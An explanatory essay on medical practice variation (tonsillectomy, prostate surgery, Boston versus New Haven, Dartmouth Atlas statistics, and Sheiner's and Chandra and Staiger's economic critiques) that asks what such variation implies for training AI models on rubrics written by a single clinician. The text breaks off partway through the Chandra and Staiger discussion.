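# Medical practice variation as evidence of how far clinical standards diverge, and what it means for training AI on one expert's criteria

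## How practice variation is measured, and what a rubric reward is

Medical practice variation is the difference in how often, or how, doctors, hospitals or regions treat similar patients. A typical case comes from Ohio in 1992–93, among women with early-stage breast cancer who were on Medicare, the US federal insurance for people aged 65 and over. In the Elyria region, 48% of these women had breast-sparing surgery, which removes the tumour and leaves the breast, compared with 23% in the adjoining Cleveland region, according to the Dartmouth Atlas' *Preference-sensitive care*. Clinical trials had found that survival was about the same after this surgery as after the usual alternative, mastectomy, which removes the whole breast.

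Health researchers have collected contrasts of this kind since the 1970s, mainly because of their implications for patients and the cost of care. They now matter for artificial intelligence too, because developers train AI models to give medical answers that satisfy criteria written by clinicians, sometimes by one clinician per question. If doctors' ideas of good care differ as widely as their treatment rates, what a model learns depends heavily on which doctor writes the criteria. Whether treatment rates reflect those ideas depends on how researchers calculate the rates.

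### Counting treatments by where patients live

Researchers usually measure practice variation with small-area analysis. John Wennberg, a doctor trained in epidemiology, and Alan Gittelsohn published their first such study in 1973. They divided Vermont into 13 areas according to the hospital that each town's residents used most. According to Bronner and Goodman (2022), in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, the two men expected to find widespread shortages of care but instead found large differences between areas in most of the things they counted. Wennberg's group at Dartmouth took the method nationwide in 1996 with the Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care, which has since become the standard reference.

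The Atlas team drew its areas by using every Medicare hospital stay of 1992 and 1993 to assign each ZIP code (the US postcode) to the town whose hospitals its residents used most. The Dartmouth Atlas' *Appendix on the Geography of Health Care in the United States* (1999) uses Windsor, Vermont, as an example. Only 36.8% of hospital stays by people from the village of Reading were at Windsor's one hospital, but no other town had a larger share, so Reading was assigned to Windsor. Pomfret's residents also used the Windsor hospital most, but the team moved Pomfret to a neighbouring area to keep each area connected on the map. The final Windsor area had 8,165 people. Its Medicare residents had 679 hospital stays in the two years, 394 of them (58%) in Windsor.

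The same procedure across the country gave 3,436 hospital service areas (HSAs), which are local markets for ordinary hospital care. The team then grouped these by where residents went for major heart surgery and neurosurgery, and merged regions that had fewer than 120,000 people or sent too many patients elsewhere. This produced 306 hospital referral regions (HRRs), the unit in most of the Atlas's published comparisons. Some residents get care outside their HSA, as in the Windsor area, where other towns' doctors handled 42% of stays. A smaller share leave the larger HRRs. Both maps still reflect the travel patterns of the early 1990s because the team has kept the original boundaries so that figures stay comparable over time.

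Researchers then count each treatment in the area where the patient lives, wherever it took place. If a Windsor resident has a hip replaced in Boston, the operation counts toward Windsor's rate, not Boston's. Otherwise, a city with a famous hospital would have a high rate merely because outsiders travel there. The crude rate is the number of treatments divided by the number of Medicare enrollees in the area.

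Older people have more operations, so the team adjusts the crude rate. The Dartmouth Atlas' *Research Methods* describes the technique, indirect standardisation. The team sorts enrollees by sex, by race (black or non-black) and into five age bands, and applies the national rate for each group to the area's own population. The sum is the number of treatments one would expect if the area followed the national pattern. Then:

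adjusted rate = national rate × (observed treatments ÷ expected treatments)

Suppose a region has 10,000 enrollees under 75 and 5,000 who are 75 or older, and the national rates for some operation are 4 and 8 per 1,000 in those groups. Adjusting only for age, we would expect 40 + 40 = 80 operations. If residents had 120, the region's adjusted rate is 1.5 times the national rate. Spending, unlike counts of operations, must also be adjusted for price because Medicare pays more for the same service in some places than in others. The team gives each kind of hospital stay a single national price before it compares regions.

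The adjustment accounts for how sick people are only roughly, through age. A region whose 70-year-olds have worse hearts than average will still show more heart surgery after it. Correcting for how sick the patients being compared are, called risk adjustment, is a separate and much harder step. The Ohio figures avoid part of the problem because they are shares of women who already had breast cancer, so a higher incidence of the disease in Elyria could not have produced the gap. Most Atlas rates are per 1,000 enrollees, so they reflect both how many people fall ill and how doctors treat them.

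### Measures of spread, and what chance does to them

Studies of practice variation often summarize it with two figures. The highest-to-lowest ratio is the highest area's rate divided by the lowest area's rate. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the rates (roughly, their typical distance from the average) divided by the average. A coefficient of 0.3 means area rates are typically about 30% above or below the average.

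Chance inflates both when areas are small. In the invented example below, every area has the same illness, the same doctors' habits and the same true rate of 2 operations per 1,000 residents a year, so the observed rates differ only by chance. The count of a rare event typically differs from its expected value by about the square root of that value, which is 2 operations (50%) where 4 are expected and 20 (5%) where 400 are expected.

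| | Ten small areas | Ten large areas |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in each area | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected operations in each | 4 | 400 |
| Operations that took place | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 | 370, 380, 380, 390, 400, 400, 410, 410, 420, 440 |
| Highest-to-lowest ratio | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.50 | 0.05 |

An eightfold difference among the small areas here has nothing to do with medicine. The ratio also uses only the highest and lowest areas, so adding areas to a study can raise it but never lower it.

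Statisticians have a remedy, which is to subtract the part of the spread that chance would produce. The result is the systematic component of variation. Diehr, Cain and colleagues (1994), in *An Empirical Study of Small-Area Variation for ICD-9 Surgical Procedures*, give it as:

systematic component = average of ((observed − expected) ÷ expected)² − average of (1 ÷ expected)

For the small areas in the table both terms equal 0.25, and for the large ones both equal 0.0025, so the systematic component is correctly zero in each case. The formula also explains Diehr and colleagues' rule of thumb that most of the observed variation is probably chance when the smallest area expects fewer than 10 procedures. With 10 expected cases, chance alone gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.3, and they found that real studies typically report 0.3 to 0.5. The Atlas team withholds any rate based on fewer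 than 26 expected events. At that threshold chance still contributes a coefficient of about 0.2, though for common operations most HRRs expect far more than 26 events.

Ibáñez, Librero and colleagues (2009), in *Is there much variation in variation?*, compared rates of six procedures across 147 Spanish health areas. For knee replacement, the highest rate was 29 times the lowest, but this ratio fell to 5.6 when they excluded the top and bottom 5% of areas. For two of the procedures, some areas had no cases, so the ratio could not be calculated. They conclude that the ratio of highest to lowest rate is the most intuitive of the measures and the least robust.

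All six Spanish procedures varied more than chance would allow, as did all but three of the 153 that Diehr and colleagues studied in the counties of Washington State. This test is fairly easy to pass, because nearly any difference is statistically significant when there are many large areas. Hip fracture passed with a systematic component of only 0.07, compared with 0.25 for knee replacement. The Spanish model also did not adjust for differences in how common a disease was.

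### Warranted and unwarranted variation

Hip fracture shows that variation need not be a fault. People who break a hip are in great pain and go to hospital, the diagnosis is plain, and surgeons everywhere agree on repair. The remaining differences between US regions appear to follow the fracture rate, which is higher in a belt from Texas to the Carolinas. Variation is warranted when illness, evidence or the preferences of informed patients account for it, and unwarranted otherwise. Wennberg (2002), in *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery*, defined unwarranted variation as variation that illness and patient preference do not explain. Bronner and Goodman add evidence of effectiveness to the definition.

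Researchers measure the total spread, subtract what they can attribute to legitimate causes, and call the remainder "unwarranted". If they measure illness poorly, some of the variation it causes stays in the remainder and the unwarranted part looks too large. They can't subtract the effect of patient preference using Medicare's files, which record diagnoses, procedures, dates and payments but not what the patient wanted. The difference between 48% in Elyria and 23% in Cleveland might in principle reflect what women in the two places asked for. Wennberg's group thinks this very unlikely, but nobody can confirm that from claims data.

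The opposite error, which gets less attention, is to assume that a rate is right because it is the same everywhere. If every region makes the same mistake, comparing their rates will not reveal it.

Wennberg sorts care into three categories, because the causes of variation differ between them.

Effective care is care of proven benefit that nearly every eligible patient should get, such as regular eye examinations for people with diabetes. The right rate is close to 100%, so researchers can recognise a shortfall without comparing regions. Wennberg's example is beta-blockers, drugs that reduce the strain on the heart, for patients leaving hospital after a heart attack. He looked at the 37 regions with the most highly ranked US heart hospitals. Only 83% of ideal candidates received the drug in the best region, and fewer than 40% did in the worst.

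Preference-sensitive care has two or more acceptable options, and the choice should depend on the patient's values. Breast surgery is the standard example. To keep their breast, some women will accept radiation and some risk that the cancer returns, and others will not. The right rate for each treatment depends on what informed patients would choose, which is usually unknown.

Supply-sensitive care is care whose frequency depends on local capacity, with little evidence on the right amount. One example is how often heart patients return for check-ups. Cardiologists' appointment books are generally full, so a region with twice as many cardiologists per head has about twice as many appointments and brings similar patients back about twice as often. The Dartmouth Atlas' 2007 brief *Supply-sensitive care* notes that medical textbooks had no evidence-based guidance on how far apart these visits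 should be. Doctors in the region with more cardiologists may therefore see patients more often without believing that frequent visits are better, or even noticing that theirs are frequent.

### What a rubric reward is

Training an AI model on medical questions requires a number for every answer. In reinforcement learning the model writes many answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that answers of the high-scoring kind become more likely. For arithmetic a short program can check the result. Most medical questions have no answer key, so developers ask a clinician to write a rubric: a list of criteria, each worth some points. A second language model, the grader, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. Then:

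reward = points earned ÷ points possible

If criterion *i* is worth *w*ᵢ points, and *m*ᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is Σ*w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ. Some rubrics also deduct points for dangerous advice, in which case the denominator includes only the positive points.

Suppose a woman of 68 with early-stage breast cancer asks which operation she should have, and a surgeon writes this invented rubric:

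- The answer explains that survival is about the same after either operation (5 points).
- The answer asks what matters most to her, such as keeping the breast or avoiding radiation (3 points).
- The answer recommends breast-sparing surgery (2 points).

An answer that explains the survival figures, asks about her priorities and leaves the choice open scores 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. One that does all this and also recommends breast-sparing surgery scores 1.0, and training will push the model towards it. If a surgeon who favours mastectomy wrote the rubric and reversed the last criterion, the answer that scored 1.0 would drop to 0.8, and the same answer with a recommendation of mastectomy would score 1.0. The criterion about survival would hardly change from one surgeon to another, because trials have settled that question, but the last criterion depends on which surgeon writes it.

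The reward target is the standard an answer has to meet to score higher. When one expert writes the rubric, the target is that expert's view of a good answer, including the parts on which colleagues would differ.

### A treatment rate is not a standard

A rubric records what a clinician thinks is right. A treatment rate measures how often a treatment was given, which depends on illness, patients' wishes, doctors' advice, free beds and luck. Comparing rates can therefore understate or overstate how much clinicians disagree. Two surgeons who each operate on 10 of the same 100 patients have identical rates, even if they picked entirely different patients. Two cardiologists who would give the same advice about any patient can have very different visit rates because one works where cardiologists are plentiful.

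The three categories of care differ in how likely variation is to reflect real disagreement among doctors. Doctors who underuse effective care mostly accept the treatment but lack the reminders and follow-up needed to deliver it, so variation there is weak evidence of differing standards. For supply-sensitive care, there may be no articulated standard to disagree about. Differences in rates are most likely to reflect differences in opinion for preference-sensitive care, but there the patient's own wishes ought to decide, and the data don't include them. The size of the variation in rates is therefore only a starting point for anyone choosing a rubric's author, who needs to know how much of it comes from differences in what doctors think is right.

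## The case that doctors' opinions and local supply drive the differences

Wennberg and his Dartmouth colleagues think most practice variation comes from doctors and hospitals rather than patients. In their view, doctors' opinions largely determine how often people get discretionary treatments such as knee replacement, and the local number of beds and specialists largely determines how often people with chronic illnesses see a doctor or go into hospital. They cite several cases in which treatment rates changed or differed sharply though the patients were much the same, and they use national data to argue against other explanations.

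### Tonsils in England and Vermont

The earliest example comes from England, where J. Alison Glover, a British doctor, reported in 1938 that some school districts removed children's tonsils nearly ten times as often as others. According to Wennberg (2005), in *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions*, Glover traced the differences to how districts chose children for the operation. One doctor, the school health officer, examined the pupils and decided. Most treatment rates combine the decisions of many doctors, but here a district's rate was close to a direct measure of one doctor's threshold for operating.

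When a new officer took over in the borough of Hornsey, the tonsillectomy rate fell to a tenth of its old level within a year and stayed low for years. The children were the same, so Glover attributed the difference to the two officers' medical opinions. The operation was becoming more common nationally, so the new officer was not simply following a trend against it. By Glover's count, cited in *tonsillectomy and circumcision*, a later study of British children, the number of English elementary school pupils who had their tonsils removed rose from 42,000 to 84,000 between 1919 and 1937.

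In a report covering 1932, the Medical Officer of Health for Acton, near London, recalled comparing figures from neighbouring districts and blamed the gaps on the inspectors' "diversity of views". The widest gap was in the number of children judged to need a tonsillectomy. The officer doubted that anyone could write a standard that all the inspectors would accept. *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* reports that 61% of a group of 1,000 New York schoolchildren had lost their tonsils by about the age of 11, and that after three rounds of examination by school doctors, only 65 of the 1,000 had neither had the operation nor been recommended for it. Doctors could evidently find grounds to operate on almost any child, so their individual thresholds had a lot of room to differ.

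In the late 1960s Wennberg directed the northern New England branch of a federal programme meant to bring the newest treatments from academic hospitals to every community. People who planned such programmes saw uneven access as the main problem, so he expected to find shortages in Vermont. The state was a good place to look for the effects of the medical system because it was small, mostly rural and demographically homogeneous, so differences between local populations could not explain much.

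Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, instead took the large differences in use between neighbouring communities as a sign that doctors were unsure how well the services worked. Tonsillectomy rates again varied about tenfold across the state. The share of children who had their tonsils removed before age 15 could be 20% in one town and 60% in the next, according to the Lown Institute's *New study reveals long-term risks of tonsillectomy*. Wennberg and Gittelsohn warned that too much care, with the harm it can cause, was as real a possibility as too little.

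The tonsillectomy rate in Morrisville, Vermont, dropped much as Hornsey's had. It had been one of the highest in the state, and two of the town's doctors worked with Wennberg and Gittelsohn on the figures. Once the town's doctors knew how high their rate was, they changed their minds about the operation, and the rate fell nearly to the lowest in the state. The doctors had stayed the same, and only their information had changed. An area at the top of a small-area ranking will usually fall back a little by chance, but chance would not carry it nearly to the bottom.

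In a sample of California physicians, the children of paediatricians had fewer tonsillectomies than the children of other doctors, according to Dartmouth Medicine, the medical school's magazine. All the parents had medical training, and paediatricians' children are unlikely to be healthier than other doctors' children, so the difference probably came from how useful each specialty thought the operation was.

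By the 1980s the Dartmouth group had generalized the claim into what researchers often call professional uncertainty. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *modus operandi* (1984), the range of rates for a treatment reflects how widely doctors disagree about how best to diagnose and treat the condition.

### Two theories of prostate surgery

Uncertainty could mean that doctors have no settled view or that they hold firm but conflicting views. Wennberg found conflicting views in Maine, where he went next. He already thought of high and low rates there as rival strategies, and he calculated the cost of each. Communities where few children had their tonsils removed spent 85 cents per resident on the operation, and communities with high rates spent $4.55, according to Dartmouth Medicine. Nationwide, the low-rate strategy would have cost under $200 million and the high-rate strategy nearly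 $1 billion, in 1975 dollars.

Wennberg's group then asked Maine's doctors why some communities operated so much more than others. They focused on benign prostatic hyperplasia, a non-cancerous enlargement of the prostate that is common in older men and makes it hard to urinate. A man with the condition can have surgery to remove the excess tissue or wait to see whether it gets worse. Bronner and Goodman describe two theories that the group found. Under the preventive theory, surgeons should operate early in the illness to avoid bad outcomes later. Under the quality-of-life theory, they should operate to relieve symptoms and avoid surgery that may prove unnecessary.

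Suppose that 100 men in a town have enlarged prostates. Thirty have symptoms that trouble them badly, 50 have mild symptoms, and 20 notice nothing. A surgeon who follows the quality-of-life theory would offer surgery to the 30. A surgeon who follows the preventive theory might also offer it to the 50 with mild symptoms, for a total of 80. Both surgeons apply their standards consistently and can give reasons for them. If each wrote down criteria for good advice, the two lists would agree about the men with severe symptoms but conflict about those with mild symptoms.

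The preventive theory depends on the prediction that an untreated prostate will often do serious harm later, when surgery may be more dangerous. Researchers can test this by following men who do not have surgery. The quality-of-life theory also depends on how much a man minds his symptoms compared with the risks of an operation, which no trial can settle. Better evidence could therefore remove part of the disagreement in Maine, but it would not produce one correct rate of surgery.

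In the early 1990s, Wennberg's group was able to see how often informed patients would choose surgery. Two prepaid group practices, Kaiser Permanente in Denver and Group Health Cooperative in Seattle, gave men with enlarged prostates a decision aid, a standard set of information about the options, their risks and the patient's own priorities. The rate of prostate surgery among their members fell by 40%, to the low end of the national range, while the rate at a Group Health site in Tacoma that did not use the aid stayed the same. Wennberg infers that surgeons in most of the country operate substantially more often than informed men would want. The size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain because the study covered only two sites and one comparison site, all in prepaid plans. Still, the rate fell substantially when the men had more say in the decision, even though the men and their illness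 had not changed.

### Boston and New Haven

Wennberg reported in 1984 that Boston's doctors used twice as many resources in caring for their patients as New Haven's did. The two cities' populations are demographically well matched, and both cities have prestigious teaching hospitals (those of Harvard, Tufts and Boston University in Boston, and Yale-New Haven Hospital in New Haven). The comparison therefore addresses the objection that doctors in rural Vermont and Maine disagree because they are far from good science.

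Surgery did not account for this difference, because the two cities had nearly identical overall rates of surgery. Their surgeons did favour different operations. People in New Haven were more than twice as likely as people in Boston to have coronary bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked heart arteries, and 50% more likely to have a hysterectomy. People in Boston were twice as likely to have surgery on the carotid arteries in the neck, and 50% more likely to have a hip replaced. Wennberg attributes these patterns to differences of medical opinion between the teaching hospitals' staffs. A sicker population in one city could not explain them, since each city had the higher rate for some operations.

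Most of Boston's extra beds instead went to patients with medical conditions for which doctors could reasonably choose whether to admit them. Chronically ill patients who used Massachusetts General Hospital went into hospital 1.5 times as often as similar patients of Yale-New Haven. The ratios for two other Boston hospitals, New England Medical Center and Boston University Medical Center, were 1.9 and 2.0. Milton Roemer had already observed in 1961 that where people have health insurance, more beds bring more admissions and longer stays, which researchers now call Roemer's law.

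Death rates in the two cities were nearly the same, which the Dartmouth group takes as a sign that Boston's extra admissions did little good. The group attributed the differences in surgery between Boston and New Haven to doctors' opinions about particular operations, and the differences in medical admissions to the number of beds. The Atlas later applied both explanations to the whole country.

### What the Atlas found in each category of care

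Opinion and capacity matter least in effective care. The shortfall in beta-blocker treatment after a heart attack had largely closed a few years after the Atlas team measured it. By 2004 the national rates were 96.2% in commercial health plans, 94.0% in Medicare plans and 84.8% in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, according to Wennberg's *Variations Among Regions and Hospitals in Managing Chronic Illness* (2006). The comparison is loose because the later figures cover managed care plans and the Atlas covered traditional Medicare. Eye examination rates for people with diabetes were still well below full coverage in 2001, at about 75% in the best regions and under 50% in several others. Wennberg blames missing reminder systems, and also says some patients have so many doctors that none of them is in charge.

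The Atlas team compares variation in preference-sensitive care with variation in hip fracture, because hip fracture rates mostly follow illness. Across the 306 regions, knee replacement rates were about four times as variable as hip fracture repair rates, hip replacement rates five times, and back surgery rates about seven times. Breast-sparing surgery varied even more across the country than within Ohio. In Rapid City, South Dakota, only 1% of women with early breast cancer had it.

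Regions also differ in which operations they favour. Wennberg calls a region's pattern its surgical signature. The table gives Wennberg's rates for three neighbouring regions on Florida's Gulf coast, as ratios to the national average.

| Region | Knee replacement | Hip replacement | Back surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Myers | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.67 |
| Bradenton | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.66 |
| Tampa | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

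Bradenton's rate of back surgery matches Fort Myers', but its knee and hip replacement rates are much closer to the national average. Arthritis could raise knee and hip replacements together, and a population with more bad backs might have more back surgery, but it would be odd for illness to change in this way over such short distances. These patterns also last. A region's rate of knee replacement in 1992–93 accounts for 75% of the differences between regions in 2000–01, and the figures for hip replacement and back surgery are 81% and 51%. This persistence fits the view that surgeons have stable habits, but it would also fit stable differences between the populations, so the mix of operations is better evidence for that view.

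The number of orthopaedic surgeons per head varies more than fourfold between regions, but it accounts for only 1% of the variation in rates of knee replacement, 6% in hip replacement and 2% in back surgery. Wennberg argues that capacity does not determine which operations surgeons perform, because an orthopaedic surgeon can fill a week with knees, backs, sports injuries or wrists.

The use of supply-sensitive care rises with local supply. The number of cardiologists in a region accounts for about half of the variation in visits to cardiologists. Regions with more hospital beds admit more people with medical conditions such as heart failure, but not more people with broken hips. The Atlas team measures supply-sensitive care mainly by looking at the last six months of life of people who have died. Wennberg's reason is that these patients all had the same prognosis, so differences in illness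 are unlikely to explain differences in their care.

In the last six months of life, people who died in 2001 spent an average of 20 days in hospital in Manhattan, 10.6 in Rochester, New York, and about 6 in the lowest regions. The range was no narrower among 77 hospitals that a national magazine ranked among the country's best, where the average ran from 9.4 to 27.1 days. Patients of the University of California's hospital in Los Angeles spent 9.2 days in intensive care, compared with 2.6 days at its hospital in San Francisco, although the same board governs both. Wennberg says that doctors at such hospitals don't know about these differences until they see the Atlas data.

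Studying only people who died does not fully control for differences in illness. One person may have slowly worsening lung disease for the last six months of life, while another is in good health until a stroke. Doctors also don't know in advance which patients will die. Still, a threefold difference in hospital days between regions is hard to explain by differences in causes of death alone. Hospitals that spent heavily on patients in their last six months had also spent heavily on the same patients 19 to 24 months before death.

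Wennberg estimates that supply-sensitive care accounts for more than half of Medicare spending. He describes preference-sensitive care as another significant portion and effective care as a relatively small one. The table below uses the 2000–01 figures from his 2006 lecture and sets the rate in the lowest-spending group of regions at 1.00.

| Regions by Medicare spending per person | Spending | Effective care | Discretionary surgery | Hospital days, last six months of life | Specialist visits, last six months of life |
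|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15% below average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Up to 15% below average | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| Up to 15% above average | 1.38 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 1.82 |
| More than 15% above average | 1.66 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.69 | 2.54 |

The highest-spending regions spend 66% more per person than the lowest. Their patients spend more days in hospital and see specialists far more often, but they do not get more discretionary surgery or effective care. Rates of discretionary surgery vary a great deal from region to region, as in Florida, but high and low rates occur at every level of spending, so they largely cancel out in the averages.

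Most of these figures are from the 1990s and early 2000s, and individual rates have certainly changed since, as the beta-blocker figures did. The claim about causes is less likely to go out of date, and it depends on an inference.

### The argument by elimination

Wennberg says that illness, patient preference and science together explain little of the variation that the Atlas team sees. Wennberg, Brownlee and colleagues (2008) draw the conclusion that local medical opinion and the local supply of resources drive many, if not most, of doctors' clinical decisions. They use the same subtraction that isolates unwarranted variation, but they also give the remainder a cause:

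variation from opinion and capacity = total variation − variation from illness − variation from evidence − variation from informed preference

It works only if the researchers can estimate each term that they subtract, and if nothing is missing from the list.

The usual objection is that regions that give more care may have sicker patients. Wennberg and colleagues reply that 20 years of data show remarkably little correlation between a region's rate of severe chronic illness and its Medicare spending per person. Spending still varies 2.5-fold after they adjust for prices, age, race and underlying health. Their reply depends on the quality of the health adjustment, which critics such as the economist Louise Sheiner consider inadequate.

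Scientific evidence is easier to rule out as a cause of the differences. Doctors across the United States can read the same journals, so where a trial has settled a question, there is no scientific reason for rates to differ between regions. Where no trial exists, as for how far apart to schedule check-ups, science can't explain the rates either.

Ruling out patients' preferences is the weakest step in the argument. Medicare's files don't record preferences, so the Dartmouth group relies on trials of decision aids for breast cancer, chest pain and back pain. Wennberg concludes from these trials that doctors' opinions correspond poorly to patients' preferences, and that informed patients usually choose less surgery. He therefore doubts that women in Columbus, where only 12% had breast-sparing surgery, wanted it so much less than women in Elyria did. His doubt is reasonable for two cities in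 one state, but less certain for Rapid City, where some women may live hours from the nearest radiation clinic and might sensibly prefer an operation that usually spares them daily trips there.

One of Wennberg's own examples also complicates the claim that surgeons do more than patients want. He cites a study by Gillian Hawker and colleagues of people with arthritis who could benefit from knee surgery. These people outnumbered the operations done in the same age and sex groups by more than ten to one, but only 14% of them preferred surgery. Since 14% of ten is 1.4, the people who wanted an operation still outnumbered the operations by at least 40%.

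For supply-sensitive care, the group must also assume that beds and specialists create demand rather than follow it. Hospitals might instead expand where many people have heart failure. Admissions for hip fracture don't rise with the number of beds, but this is only weak evidence against that possibility, because a hospital board planning for heart patients would not build according to the local fracture rate. Capacity also explains only about half of the regional variation in medical admissions, specialist visits and angiography (X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries), by Wennberg and colleagues' own estimate. The explanation for the other half could be opinion or something else, such as payment. The Dartmouth group says that paying doctors separately for each service strengthens the effect of spare capacity.

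Even where a doctor's opinion causes the variation, that doctor may not be the one who gives the treatment. Schippa, Gaspar and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing practice variation by its sources*, studied varicose veins in the Netherlands, where patients need a referral from a general practitioner to see a specialist. They used the 2017 insurance records of about 5.1 million people to compare 90 postal regions. After they adjusted for measures of need and preference, the coefficient of variation was between 0.87 and 0.96 for the chance of a first specialist visit. Among people who had made that visit, it was only 0.14 to 0.25 for the chance of treatment, and the specialists reduced the regional variation that existed before patients reached them.

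Schippa and colleagues attribute much of the spread to referral habits, although that share would also include any differences in patients' need or desire for treatment that their data missed. Varicose veins are often a cosmetic complaint, so patients' wishes may matter more than with a heart condition. Still, regional treatment rates alone would greatly overstate how much Dutch specialists disagree about varicose veins.

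A similar caution applies to the Florida surgeons. Wennberg explains surgical signatures as the result of surgeons specialising in certain operations and then finding enough patients who meet the clinical criteria for them. Hawker's figures suggest that such patients are plentiful. If so, a surgeon in Bradenton who mostly operates on backs and a surgeon in Fort Myers who also does many knees could agree completely about who qualifies for each operation and still have different rates, because they spend their time differently. The Maine surgeons, however, did disagree about which men should have surgery, and they could say why. The Dartmouth data can't show how many of the other differences in surgery come from such disagreement, because claims record what surgeons did and not whom they would have turned away.

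## The case that much of the variation is justified

Wennberg's argument by elimination can fail in two ways. Researchers may underestimate how much of the variation illness explains. Even if they don't, some of the remaining variation may be justified, because doctors and hospitals are not all good at the same things. Economists have raised both objections, mainly using data on Medicare spending, heart attacks and chest X-rays.

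### Sicker states, higher spending

Sheiner (2014), in *Why the Geographic Variation in Health Care Spending Cannot Tell Us Much*, compared average Medicare spending per person in 48 US states in 2008. She counted hospital, physician and other professional services, but not long-term care or prescription drugs. Spending was lowest in Utah, at $5,371, and highest in Maryland, at $8,937.

She then used regression to estimate how much of this variation was associated with other differences between the states. Income alone accounted for 15%, and income and Medicare's local prices together accounted for 22%. Adding one health measure, the share of adults with diabetes, raised the figure to 72%. Adding the shares of people who were black or uninsured, and the share of elderly people who were under 75, raised it to 81%. Before these adjustments, the fifth of Medicare patients in the highest-spending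 states cost $2,431 more per person than the fifth in the lowest-spending states, a gap of 40%. After the adjustments, the gap was $348, or 5%.

Dartmouth researchers had reached a very different result with a similar list of health problems. Adjusting for age, race, income, self-reported health, diabetes, blood pressure, weight and smoking removed only about 30% of the gap between the highest and lowest fifths. The main difference is that they adjusted for each person's health, while Sheiner used state averages.

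Sheiner explains with a model why averages account for more. A person's spending depends on health problems that researchers can observe (*O*), problems that they can't (*U*), and the practice style of the state's doctors (*P*):

spending = α + β*O* + γ*U* + *P* + chance

The regression includes only *O*, so its estimate of what a unit of observed illness costs also picks up whatever tends to come with it. Among people in the same state, that estimate is β + γδ, where δ is the unobserved illness that usually accompanies a unit of observed illness. Between state averages, it is larger:

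β + γδ + γ*z* + *x*

Here *z* is the additional unobserved illness in states where observed illness is common. For example, someone with diabetes in West Virginia, where about 12% of adults have it, may have had it longer than someone with diabetes in Minnesota, where about 6% do. The last term, *x*, is the extent to which doctors in sicker states treat all their patients more intensively.

Sheiner has good evidence that *z* is large. She used a telephone survey of health habits, which avoids a bias in billing records, where doctors who test more also record more illness. When one state had a smoking rate 1 percentage point higher than another, its share of people in poor health was about 0.3 points higher. The relationship between smoking and poor health among individuals implied a difference of only 0.02 points. She also tested how well other health measures could stand in for a missing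 one, using self-reported poor health as the missing measure. Individual data on smoking, weight, exercise, diabetes and insurance explained 30% of the differences between states, and state averages of the same measures explained 74%.

The dispute is mostly about *x*, because a state regression counts it as illness even though it describes what doctors do. Doctors may reasonably adapt to their typical patient, which would not be a fault. Hospitals may instead bill Medicare more heavily where their younger patients are uninsured and bring in little money. Or sicker states may have less effective doctors, which is close to the Dartmouth view. The Dartmouth researchers had suggested that doctors make better choices in states with high social capital, meaning trust and community involvement. Sheiner found that social capital predicted lower Medicare spending, but its effect fell to about zero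 once she controlled for diabetes. This counts against one version of the Dartmouth explanation, though she concedes that the social capital index may be a poor measure of how doctors decide.

The economist David Cutler, in a comment published with Sheiner's paper, argues that diabetes alone can't explain as much of the difference in spending as the regression implies. He cites research in which older people with a history of diabetes cost at most about twice as much as similar people without it. If so, raising the diabetes rate from 6% to 12% should raise average spending by about 6%, but Sheiner's estimate is almost 40%. The diabetes rate must therefore be correlated with other things that strongly affect spending, and the state averages don't show how much of their effect comes from other illness and how much from doctors' behaviour.

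State averages also miss differences over shorter distances. After adjusting for prices, the top fifth of states spend 29% more than the bottom fifth, while the top fifth of HRRs spend 52% more than the bottom fifth. In an earlier paper, Cutler and Sheiner found that population characteristics could account for most of the variation between HRRs, so the result may hold at that level too. It would still be about total spending, which can be the same in two places that favour different operations.

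For surgery, her results are mixed. States with more diabetes repaired more broken hips but did fewer hip replacements, possibly because diabetes makes elective surgery riskier. A regression on Medicare spending, smoking, diabetes and obesity accounted for 73% of state differences in hip replacement and 47% in knee replacement, but almost none in back surgery, the operation that varied most in the Atlas team's comparison. Patients' health probably explains much more of the regional variation in Medicare spending than the Dartmouth group allows, and a study of people who moved between regions attributes about half of that variation to patients. Health is a weaker explanation for Bradenton's high rate of back surgery.

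### Regions that get better at what they do

Doctors who adapt to their typical patient may also become better at treating that kind of patient. Chandra and Staiger (2007), in *Productivity Spillovers in Health Care*, built a model of heart attack care on this idea. A doctor chooses between intensive treatment, which reopens or bypasses the blocked artery, and medical treatment, which mainly relies on drugs that dissolve the clot. For each option:

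benefit = patient's suitability + α × share of the region's patients who get the same treatment

The second term is a spillover from other patients' care. Doctors learn from colleagues who do the same work, hospitals acquire the staff and equipment for the usual treatment, and specialists may move to places that use their skills. In the invented example below, a patient's chance of surviving a year rises by 1 percentage point for every 10% of the region's patients who get the same treatment.

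| Chance of surviving a year | Region where 70% get intensive treatment | Region where 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, with drugs | 73% | 77% |
| Patient A, with intensive treatment | 76% | 72% |
| Patient B (frail), with drugs | 73% | 77% |
| Patient B (frail), with intensive treatment | 67% | 63% |

Patient A should have intensive treatment in the first region and drugs in the second, so two cardiologists from these regions could agree on every fact and goal and still write different criteria for A's care. Patient B should have drugs in both regions, but is 4 points worse off in the first because doctors there have less practice at managing patients with drugs.

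Chandra and Staiger tested the model on the hospital charts of about 139,000 Medicare patients who had heart attacks in the mid-1990s. They counted care as intensive if, within 30 days, the patient had cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart and its arteries. After they adjusted for the patients' condition, the rate was 34.5% in a region at the 10th percentile and 58.3% in one at the 90th.

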